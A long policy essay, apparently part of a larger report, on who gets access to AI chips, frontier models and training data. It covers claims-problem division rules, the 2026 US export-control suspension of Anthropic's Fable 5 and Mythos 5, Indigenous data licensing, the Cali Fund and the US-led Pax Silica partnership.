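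The supporters' best evidence came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* quotes him telling investors in 2025 that "everything is sold out" and that AI start-ups were scrambling for capacity. Nvidia then explained that he had meant rentals. It said that September that cloud companies had rented out all their running H100s and H200s, but that it had enough of both chips to fill every new order without delay. It also denied that making the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, had reduced its supply of other models.

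Both accounts could be true. A start-up that rents its computing power may find nothing available while Nvidia still has chips to sell, because a cloud company needs time, electricity and a building before it can run new chips. A first claim on chips would do little for that start-up. Nvidia's assurance about unfilled orders covered only the H100 and H200, which were no longer its newest products, so it doesn't rule out a queue for Blackwells.

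Each side also had money at stake. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, and a buyer as large as Microsoft would gain from being served first. Nvidia's order books would show how long American customers wait and whether the wait grows when exports rise. Since January 2026, anyone applying to sell H200-class chips to China has also had to give the Commerce Department supporting data on supply. Neither the order books nor the supply data have been made public.

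Nvidia now accepts the principle, at least in public. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, according to Eastland. Huang said he did not know its details.

### Contracts and prepaid capacity

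Chip makers and their suppliers already run their own queue, and a buyer can get a good place in it by committing early. In May 2024 SK Hynix's chief executive said the company's high-bandwidth memory was sold out for that year and almost sold out for 2025. Micron had said much the same two months earlier. A newcomer wanting to build AI chips in early 2025 would have found most of the two companies' high-bandwidth memory already promised to others.

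Buyers also pay in advance. TSMC's accounts include money customers have paid to reserve factory capacity, and Nvidia's accounts include prepaid supply and capacity agreements. Cloud companies ask for similar commitments. CoreWeave, a US company that rents out Nvidia chips, reported in its 2025 share prospectus that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from contracts under which customers pay whether or not they use the service. These contracts typically ran two to five years, and customers usually paid 15% to 25% of the total up front.

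Advance payments make commercial sense because a chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and paying early moves some of the risk from the builder to the buyers. But the arrangement favours buyers who have cash and can predict their needs several years ahead, much as advance orders for Covid-19 vaccines favoured rich countries. A university or government ministry that depends on an annual budget can rarely sign a four-year contract.

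A legal first claim would strengthen these private arrangements more than correct them. Under the GAIN bill, an American order counts towards a backlog only if it is recorded in a purchase order, a contract or some other standard commercial form. Large companies with standing orders could easily show a backlog, but a start-up that had never placed an order could not.

### Other ways to divide too little

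Putting one buyer first is only one way to share out a limited supply. Economists call the general case a claims problem. Barry O'Neill gave it its modern form in *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982). An amount *E* is available, each party *i* has a claim *cᵢ*, and the claims add up to more than *E*. A division rule gives each party an award *xᵢ* of at least zero and at most *cᵢ*, and the awards add up to *E*.

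Suppose there are 100 units of chips and four countries order 90, 40, 20 and 10, or 160 in all.

| Rule | A orders 90 | B orders 40 | C orders 20 | D orders 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest order first | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional division | 56.25 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Constrained equal awards | 35 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Talmud rule | 65 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Proportional division gives every country 62.5% of its order, because the supply of 100 is 62.5% of the 160 ordered. Constrained equal awards gives every country the same amount, but never more than it ordered. C and D therefore receive their full orders, and A and B split the remaining 70 equally.

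Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the last rule in *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud* (1985), a paper that explained some puzzling ancient rulings on estates too small to pay their debts. The rule builds on a principle for two claimants, in which each concedes whatever part he does not claim and they split the disputed part equally. In the table, A and B have 85 units between them. B claims only 40, so he concedes 45 to A, while A concedes nothing. They split the disputed 40 equally, so A gets 65 and B gets 20. Any other pair of countries in that row divides its combined units by the same principle.

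The GAIN AI Act matches none of these rows because it ranks only some of the claimants. If A is the United States and B is China, the act puts A ahead of B but doesn't rank the smaller countries, C and D, so their share would depend on the seller. The seller could supply A in full and give the last 10 units to B, or it could fill the orders of C and D, send the other 70 units to A and send none to B.

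William Thomson's 2003 survey of this field compares the rules by their formal properties. One that bears directly on chips is whether a buyer gains by exaggerating its order. If A orders 180 units instead of 90, proportional division raises its award from 56.25 to 72 at the others' expense, so anyone using that rule would have to check whether the orders are real. A's award stays at 35 under constrained equal awards and at 65 under the Talmud rule. Under equal awards, however, A can gain by splitting its order among nine subsidiaries that each ask for 10. There are then twelve claimants with 8⅓ units each, and A's subsidiaries collect 75. Anyone using equal awards would therefore have to find out who owns each buyer. Splitting the order changes nothing under proportional division.

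All of the rules take the claims as given. A fifth country might have hospitals and universities that could use 30 units but be unable to afford any. If only orders count, its claim is zero, and it gets nothing under any rule in the table because no award can exceed a claim. If its need counted as a claim of 30, it would still get nothing where the largest order comes first, but it would get about 16 units under proportional division, 15 under the Talmud rule and 23⅓ under constrained equal awards. Those units would come out of the other countries' awards. Under constrained equal awards, A and B would each drop from 35 units to 23⅓.

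## Who decides which countries may use the strongest models?

The company that develops a model normally decides who may use it and where. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to override such a decision for the first time, and for 18 days nobody abroad could use the two newest models from Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude. Other governments could ask Anthropic or the US government for access but had no formal part in either's decisions.

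### How Anthropic chose its first users

The dispute was about models that are unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which defenders can repair and attackers can use to break into systems. Anthropic therefore kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public when it announced the model in April 2026, and gave it to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

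Anthropic looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many people through a few users, because everyone who runs a common program benefits when its maker fixes it. But it favours large suppliers over, say, the tax office of a country with five million inhabitants, which may run software that nobody else uses. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not name the new participants. Outsiders therefore cannot check which countries it left out.

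The European Union had to lobby for access. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the two sides began negotiating the terms.

### The order of 12 June and its withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, helped check those safeguards. A person close to the company said the US government had approved the release, the Miami Herald reported.

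On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, unless they were permanent residents. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The British institute lost access in the middle of its tests.

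The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor and already known. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, called the danger grave and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out both accounts and describes the facts as murky.

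On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether his department had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They wanted answers by 26 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

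On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He called the listed organisations "trusted partners" and reserved the right to change the list at any time. They were major US firms and government agencies, according to Reddie (2026), and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) confirms that all were American. A French engineer at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5, but no French company could. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

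On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

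Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not, even though it no longer needed a licence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about its other partners, at home and abroad.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Users abroad had received only the two models' answers, not copies of the models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that to call this an export, the Commerce Department had to treat the model itself as a controlled item and access to it as a transfer of that item. The firm regards both legal claims as new.

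US export rules cover information as well as goods. They define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use something. If an American company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". For example, showing controlled chip designs to a visiting Indian colleague counts as exporting them to India.

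However, the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that lawmakers thought the bureau did not yet have this power.

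*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review* blog, compares access to a model with access to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to source code, though slowly and with difficulty. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled export, it is hard to see why the possibility of learning about a model from its answers should make access to the model one.

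The best reply is that a model's answers can pass on a great deal. In distillation, a developer puts a huge number of questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign developers such as China's DeepSeek of doing this. Even a single answer may matter. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that a foreign adversary does not need a model's parameters if it can get controlled information by asking for it. If an American engineer would need a licence to email certain instructions to a customer in Russia, it would be odd if a model could send them without one.

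That reasoning supports a control on certain answers better than a ban on all foreign use. Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's legal basis plausible overall but doubts that remote use is an export in itself. He thinks a total ban would also need the argument that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also didn't identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone make.

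The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. That risk might justify keeping the models from people in those countries, but it does little to explain why the ban included Canadians. The letter also relied on a power the department had never used, which allows it to place temporary controls on emerging technologies.

The department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires a company to apply for a licence, with no public consultation. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) notes that officials had fairly regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in July that other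 departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. The State Department, which manages relations with the allies that lost access, therefore had no formal say.

The one known lawsuit came from an American customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers. It depended on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada who were Canadian. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export law, and that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from some controls. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. The bureau has since claimed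 similar authority over remote access to chips.

### Restriction by request

The US government can also limit access to a model without issuing an order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of users. OpenAI said the government had requested this and that it had told officials who was taking part. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 users. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent because it would keep the best tools from many people who could use them, including "global partners" (quoted in Constellation Research, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*). The company began a general release on 9 July, after the Trump administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

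The request followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The executive order invites developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release, and to work with officials to choose who gets early access. Taking part is voluntary, but when a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. The order against Anthropic may therefore influence other companies even if a court would have struck it down.

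### The proposal at Evian

G7 leaders (from the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, with the EU also taking part) met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both Anthropic models were switched off. Around the opening dinner, some delegates raised the ban with the American side, mainly Lutnick. They discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). Lutnick granted an exemption of the same name ten days later, but it was for American organisations, whereas the Evian proposal was meant to give foreigners access.

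The Europeans made their case in public on 17 June:

- President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted wider access to Mythos. He argued that this was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, as Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.
- Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany hoped for close coordination with the US government. The National quotes him as wanting the technology's potential to be "available for all countries", which goes well beyond a scheme for a limited number of partners. He added that Europe needed to catch up.
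- Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called it a mutual interest that Europeans could safely use the best models, because the American and European financial systems are connected. The EU also wanted to study Mythos. No European bank had access to it at the time.

The summit's guests included the leaders of Brazil, India, South Korea, Switzerland and Ukraine. South Korea's president attended the AI session, and organisers invited the founder of the Indian company Sarvam AI to a working lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It isn't clear whether any guest government helped to shape the trusted-partner proposal. China had no part in the talks, and most of the United Nations' 193 members were also absent. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, sees China's exclusion as a weakness in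 any claim the G7 might make to speak for the world.

The summit's published commitments were about studying the effects of frontier models, sharing information on cybersecurity and using common methods to test models. None gave a country access to a model. The controls ended two weeks later, which removed the most urgent reason for an exemption. As of December 2026, the G7 does not appear to have adopted a formal scheme.

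### Allied access after the summit

Allies have instead had to negotiate one at a time. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic's first proposal. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Arguments with Anthropic over the scope of ENISA's access began before the June order, so Washington was not the only cause of the delay.

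Britain had been in a stronger position, because its AI Security Institute was already testing models for several American companies. But Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute as well, saying it was available only to certain US organisations. In late September, Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give the institute new models until US officials had examined them. The institute had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

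The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). American companies could again give the institute early access for safety tests, but they were not obliged to. The change applied only to the institute, not to British companies or the public.

### The case for restriction and its cost abroad

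Governments have a good reason to be careful about who gets a model like Mythos 5 first. Anthropic rates it above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Closing an attacker's account doesn't undo an attack or make the attacker forget a flaw. If trustworthy defenders get the model some weeks before everyone else, they can repair the most dangerous flaws first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports a similar reason from a US official, who said the government wanted to examine models before Britain did so that it had time to secure American systems. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, a US-led technology partnership, also defended the June curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe.

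Anthropic had accepted much of this argument when it kept Mythos from the public. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so a head start would be useful but short.

The argument is weaker for Fable 5. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, though, the ban did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more generally that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls.

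Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out the British institute that tested its safeguards and foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have been needed to repair them. A list of approved organisations, like the one of 26 June, is a better test because officials can consider each user. But a list that admits only American organisations leaves foreign hospitals, banks and power companies to find flaws in their own systems with weaker tools. This may harm Americans too, since an attack on a European bank can spread to its American partners. Chatham House also warns that shutting out safety institutes leaves governments with less shared evidence in a crisis.

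For businesses abroad, the main problem is uncertainty. A company that built its product on Fable 5 in the second week of June lost access to the model within days, with no notice and no date for its return. It can protect itself by keeping a second model ready, but must then pay to test and maintain both. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to develop more AI of its own. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, concluded that allied governments that rely on American models can lose them at any time, without meaningful recourse.

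Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes an emerging ranking among America's allies, with some receiving broad access and others little. Countries that are not allies have even less influence. Their people lost access to Fable 5 on the same evening as the French and the Germans, but most of their governments were not at Evian to complain to Lutnick.

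## Who controls the data, and do the people it comes from have a say?

The people whose words, voices and health records go into AI models seldom have a formal say in how developers use that data. Governments can stop data from leaving a country, companies can refuse to share what they have collected, and a few Indigenous communities have written their own licences. These controls work best before anyone else copies the data or trains a model on them.

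Data are harder to control than chips because they come from billions of people in every country and copying them costs almost nothing. A hospital that sends its records abroad may no longer be able to decide who else gets them.

### Where the data come from

Public web text is the hardest kind of data to control, because its authors have already published it. Some regions supply much less of it than others. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) points out that countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America often have to use models whose training data under-represent them.

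Personal data have more legal protection. *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026) describes how Worldcoin, a project linked to OpenAI's chief executive, collected biometric data from about 300,000 Kenyans. In 2025 a Kenyan court ordered Worldcoin to delete all of the data.

Governments also hold large data collections, which they can offer to chosen developers. The Information reports that Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, will be able to train models on more than 70 billion pages of Japanese text from a government-funded institute. In languages with little text online, a single radio station's archive can be valuable.

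Some data exist only because people do labelling work, such as transcribing speech, marking objects in pictures and rating a model's answers. These workers are usually contractors with no claim on the result. TIME reported in January 2023 that Kenyans working for the outsourcing firm Sama took home $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a safety filter. The Atlantic Council's *Kenya wants to monetize its data. But at what cost?* mentions a newer kind of work, in which Indian housewives wear cameras at home to record data for AI models.

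### Claims by states and companies

Many governments claim control over data about their residents. Kenya's Digital Health Act of 2023, for example, requires organisations to store health data in the country and allows transfers abroad only in certain cases. An opinion article in The Korea Times, *Who controls data controls the future* (2026), calls such localisation the easiest form of AI sovereignty to legislate, but warns that a country still loses control if a foreign company owns the machines that process the data.

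Localisation also gives control to the state, which may not use it as the people concerned would like. Kenya's government has drafted a plan to sell anonymised public datasets. According to the Atlantic Council, the plan would give people detailed control over their personal data but leave decisions about anonymised data to institutions.

The United States and China restrict exports of data mainly because they fear what a rival could do with it. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has barred Americans from selling bulk sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. "Bulk" means health data on more than 10,000 Americans, or genomic data on more than 100. The rule applies even if the names are removed, because the department thinks a hostile government could still work out who the people are. China requires a government security review before a company sends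 abroad "important data", or personal information on more than a million people in a year (10,000 if it is sensitive).

A company's claim to data usually rests on having it, along with contracts and secrecy. Users who click "accept" may be agreeing to let the company train models on whatever they upload, and few can negotiate the terms.

### Indigenous data and the Te Hiku licence

Ordinary privacy law protects individuals, but a language or a body of traditional knowledge belongs to a group. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE principles to deal with this:

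- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them.
- Authority to control: they should decide how others use the data.
- Responsibility: users should be able to show how their work supports those peoples.
- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

The alliance meant CARE to complement the older FAIR principles, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two sets can conflict, since it is hard for a community to control data that anyone can reuse.

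Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that about 2,500 people contributed 310 hours of speech in ten days, enough to train a speech-recognition model. Large technology companies then tried to buy the rights, and the broadcaster refused, according to Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*.

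Under its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) License, the broadcaster Te Hiku Media acts as guardian of the recordings people donate. It may use them to improve its own speech tools, but only for purposes that fit Māori customary values and help to revive the language. People who use its transcription tool may not use it to build Māori datasets or language models. Te Hiku Media also accepted limits in 2024, when New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, shared archive material with it on condition that nobody made money from the access or reused the recordings in ways the two had not agreed (RNZ, 2024).

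The licence can bind only people who get data or tools from Te Hiku Media. No licence on a private archive could have stopped OpenAI from collecting audio from the internet to train Whisper, its speech-recognition model. OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper lists 1,381 hours of training audio labelled as Māori.

Māori also disagree about what such a licence should contain. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) argues that much of the discussion has relied on Eurocentric ideas of Māori society and proposes five alternatives based on the Te Hiku licence.

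### Paying for genetic data

International law has tried for longer to share the benefits of genetic resources, such as plants that a drug company might use. Under the Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, a company that wants to collect a plant first gets permission from the country, and then the two sides agree how to share any profits or other benefits. But once someone has sequenced the plant's DNA and put the result in an open database, another company can use the sequence without obtaining the plant or asking the country.

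Countries created the Cali Fund in 2024 to close this gap. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), companies that benefit from sequence data should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, without anyone having to trace each sequence to its users. The rule covers companies that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A plant breeder with sales of $200 million and a profit of $10 million would owe $100,000 based on profit or $200,000 based on revenue. The list of relevant sectors includes AI services that use sequence data. At least half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

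Payment into the Cali Fund is voluntary, and few companies have paid. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) records a single contribution of $1,000, from the British company TierraViva AI. After interest and fees, the fund ended the year with $997. By 10 November 2026, five small companies had paid a total of $10,588, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments*, although planners had hoped for about $1 billion a year. UA.News's *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target* cites an estimate that the 15 largest drug companies alone would have owed $756 million on their 2025 results.

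Companies have several reasons not to pay. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* quotes a researcher who expects a company to ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Some also fear paying twice, because countries such as Brazil and India have their own benefit-sharing laws. The drug industry objects that the fund is based on inaccurate assumptions about how companies use sequence data to discover medicines.

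At a UN summit in Armenia in October 2026, governments put off the main decisions until 2028. The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision there, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would allow payouts before then only if the fund reached $150 million, about 14,000 times what it had in November.

### Could a levy work for training data?

A levy on AI developers could likewise be based on company size. Tracing individual contributions would be even harder for web text than for DNA, and only 16% of the DNA sequences in the main databases show their country of origin. At 0.1% of revenue, a developer with annual sales of $50 billion would pay $50 million. A charge on profits would raise less, since some large developers make losses.

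The Cali Fund's record suggests that the levy would have to be compulsory. A treaty might not achieve this, because many leading developers are American and the United States has never joined the biodiversity convention. A country with a large market could act alone by charging companies that sell there. Many European countries similarly add a small charge to the price of phones or blank discs to compensate artists for private copying. In December 2025 a committee of India's industry ministry proposed letting AI developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully obtained, in return for a share of their revenue. Malawi could pass the same law, but a developer would lose less by leaving its market.

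Dividing the money would also be difficult. If it were divided by volume of text, most of it would go to rich, English-speaking countries, while dividing it by need would make the levy a form of aid. India's proposal would pay copyright holders, so a radio station might be paid for an interview while the person interviewed received nothing.

Health data may be a better place to start, because it is usually clear who collected them and where. *Health data is Kenya's new land*, an opinion article in Kenya's The Standard, proposes that developers get a community's consent before collecting data for AI and register where the data came from.

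### Does data give poorer states leverage?

If data are valuable, a poorer state might be able to trade them for money or technology. The best recent evidence comes from health agreements that the United States has offered African governments since late 2025, after closing its aid agency, USAID. These agreements exchange data for health funding, not for chips or models, but Munga and Mosero note that Kenya's agreement does not rule out using the data to train AI.

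*Zambia Will Sign $3.6 Billion Health Plan With US* (Zimba and Imray, 2026) reports that at least nine African countries agreed to send the United States data and biological specimens within five days of a request. The US government may pass them to up to ten American organisations. The supplying country can buy any resulting treatments only after the United States has met its domestic need, much like the first-claim rules for chips.

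Several governments objected, with very different results. The table also draws on ProPublica's *Digital Colonialism* (2026), Mutsaka's *A Data-sharing Clause Derailed US-Zimbabwe Health Talks* (2026), and two reports carried by allAfrica, *Kenya* (2026) and *Zambia Finalises U.S.$1.5 Bln Us Health Funding Deal As Zimbabwe Rejects Terms* (2026).

| Country | Response to the US terms | Result by October 2026 | Source |
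|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Accepted | Avoided the likely loss of over $1 billion | ProPublica |
| Kenya | Accepted, but a court suspended the deal | Appeal court let it proceed while the case continues | allAfrica |
| Zambia | Refused, then renegotiated | $1.5 billion, without the clauses on specimens and patient records | Zimba and Imray |
| Zimbabwe | Refused | US health funding ended | Mutsaka |
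| Ghana | Refused | Missed out on the new funding | allAfrica |
| Namibia | Refused, according to local media | US began phasing out HIV funding, without citing the data dispute | Mutsaka |

Zambia did best, ending up with about 50% more money than a leaked draft had offered and giving up less data. The draft offered about $1 billion over five years in return for ten years of data sharing and 25 years of information on pathogens, according to Health Policy Watch's *Zambia and Zimbabwe back away from prescriptive US health deals*. But Zambia also has copper that American companies want, so its bargaining power may not have come from its data. Zimbabwe's experience suggests that Washington can manage without one country's records when it has agreements with many others.

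Rwanda's case is closer to a trade of data for AI. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have promised $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. ICTworks' *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not* points out that the public documents do not state who will own the data or any model adapted to them. The article recommends that African governments bargain together, which would make it harder for a buyer to turn to a neighbouring country instead.

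Even a successful negotiation may leave out the people whose data would be shared. Kenya's government published its agreement only after signing it, and patients had no part in the talks. The government promised to share only aggregated, anonymised data, though Munga and Mosero warn that analysts can often identify people in such datasets. The US rule on bulk data is based on the same concern about American patients.

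### The "data colonialism" argument

Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer quoted by ProPublica, called his country's choice "the essence of digital colonialism". Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias developed a more general version of this argument in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that companies treat human life as free for the taking when they turn it into data, just as colonial powers treated land and labour. They see the similarity in the taking and in the ideas that make it seem natural, and don't claim that the violence is comparable.

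Probably the strongest objection is that copying data, unlike seizing land, does not deprive the holder of it. A Kenyan hospital still has its records after sharing them. The argument is stronger if it is about losing control and future income. Te Hiku Media could keep every recording and still lose its chance to provide Māori speech tools if a larger company used copies to offer such tools first.

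Another difficulty is that Couldry and Mejias apply the term to data collection everywhere, including in rich countries. A Californian who gives an app her location then counts as a victim of the same system as a Ugandan whose government needs money for HIV drugs, although the Californian can delete the app. Densua Mumford wrote in 2022 that the concept is useful but neglects how colonialism suppressed other peoples' ways of knowing. That history is central for Te Hiku Media, whose staff recall that their grandparents were beaten at school for speaking Māori.

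People can also lose out when nobody collects their data. If developers collected no data on African languages or patients, their models would probably work worse for Africans. This is a good reason to collect more data, but it doesn't settle who should decide how developers use it or who should profit from it.

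## Are the United States and China dividing the world between them?

The United States and China have no publicly known agreement to divide access to AI between them. Each has formed its own group of partner countries, Pax Silica for the United States and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) for China. Neither group guarantees its members any chips or models. At least one country has joined both, and more than half of the United Nations' members have joined neither.

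### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge, told a congressional committee that the question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and "who will be forced to depend on those who do", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. He said at a January event, which led to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), that he wanted American-led systems to become the global default.

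The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is short and general. Its signers intend to cooperate on investment security, on enforcing their own rules for sensitive technology and on protecting their companies from overcapacity and dumping. They do not name China. On access, they commit only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They do not define a trusted partner or mention any quantity of chips. The declaration has no procedure for voting, amending the text or complaining if access is not provided.

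This sentence guaranteed little. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving its two newest models to foreigners, and users in every other Pax Silica country lost access along with the rest of the world. The EU joined on 25 June, while both models were still switched off. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as good for European business and for the EU's "tech sovereignty". The Commission was not relying on American goodwill alone, since it had just adopted measures to build up Europe's own technology, including its chip industry.

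At the same summit in Washington, 35 economies signed a separate document, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership (the AI Opportunity Statement). It covers wider access to AI, its development and use, and digital infrastructure, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by ITIF, a Washington think tank. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) adds that the signers commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That is a real concession to US AI companies, which would face fewer rules in those markets, while the benefits to small countries are much vaguer.

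The San Francisco Declaration followed on 15 November 2026. In the full text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signers say they will jointly protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology means goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and communications networks. The text does not allocate chips or models to anyone.

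Ten countries signed it: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom. They are the same ten that had joined Pax Silica by February, when India signed its declaration, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). The EU and the countries that joined in June did not sign. The State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat", so it may invite the others to sign later.

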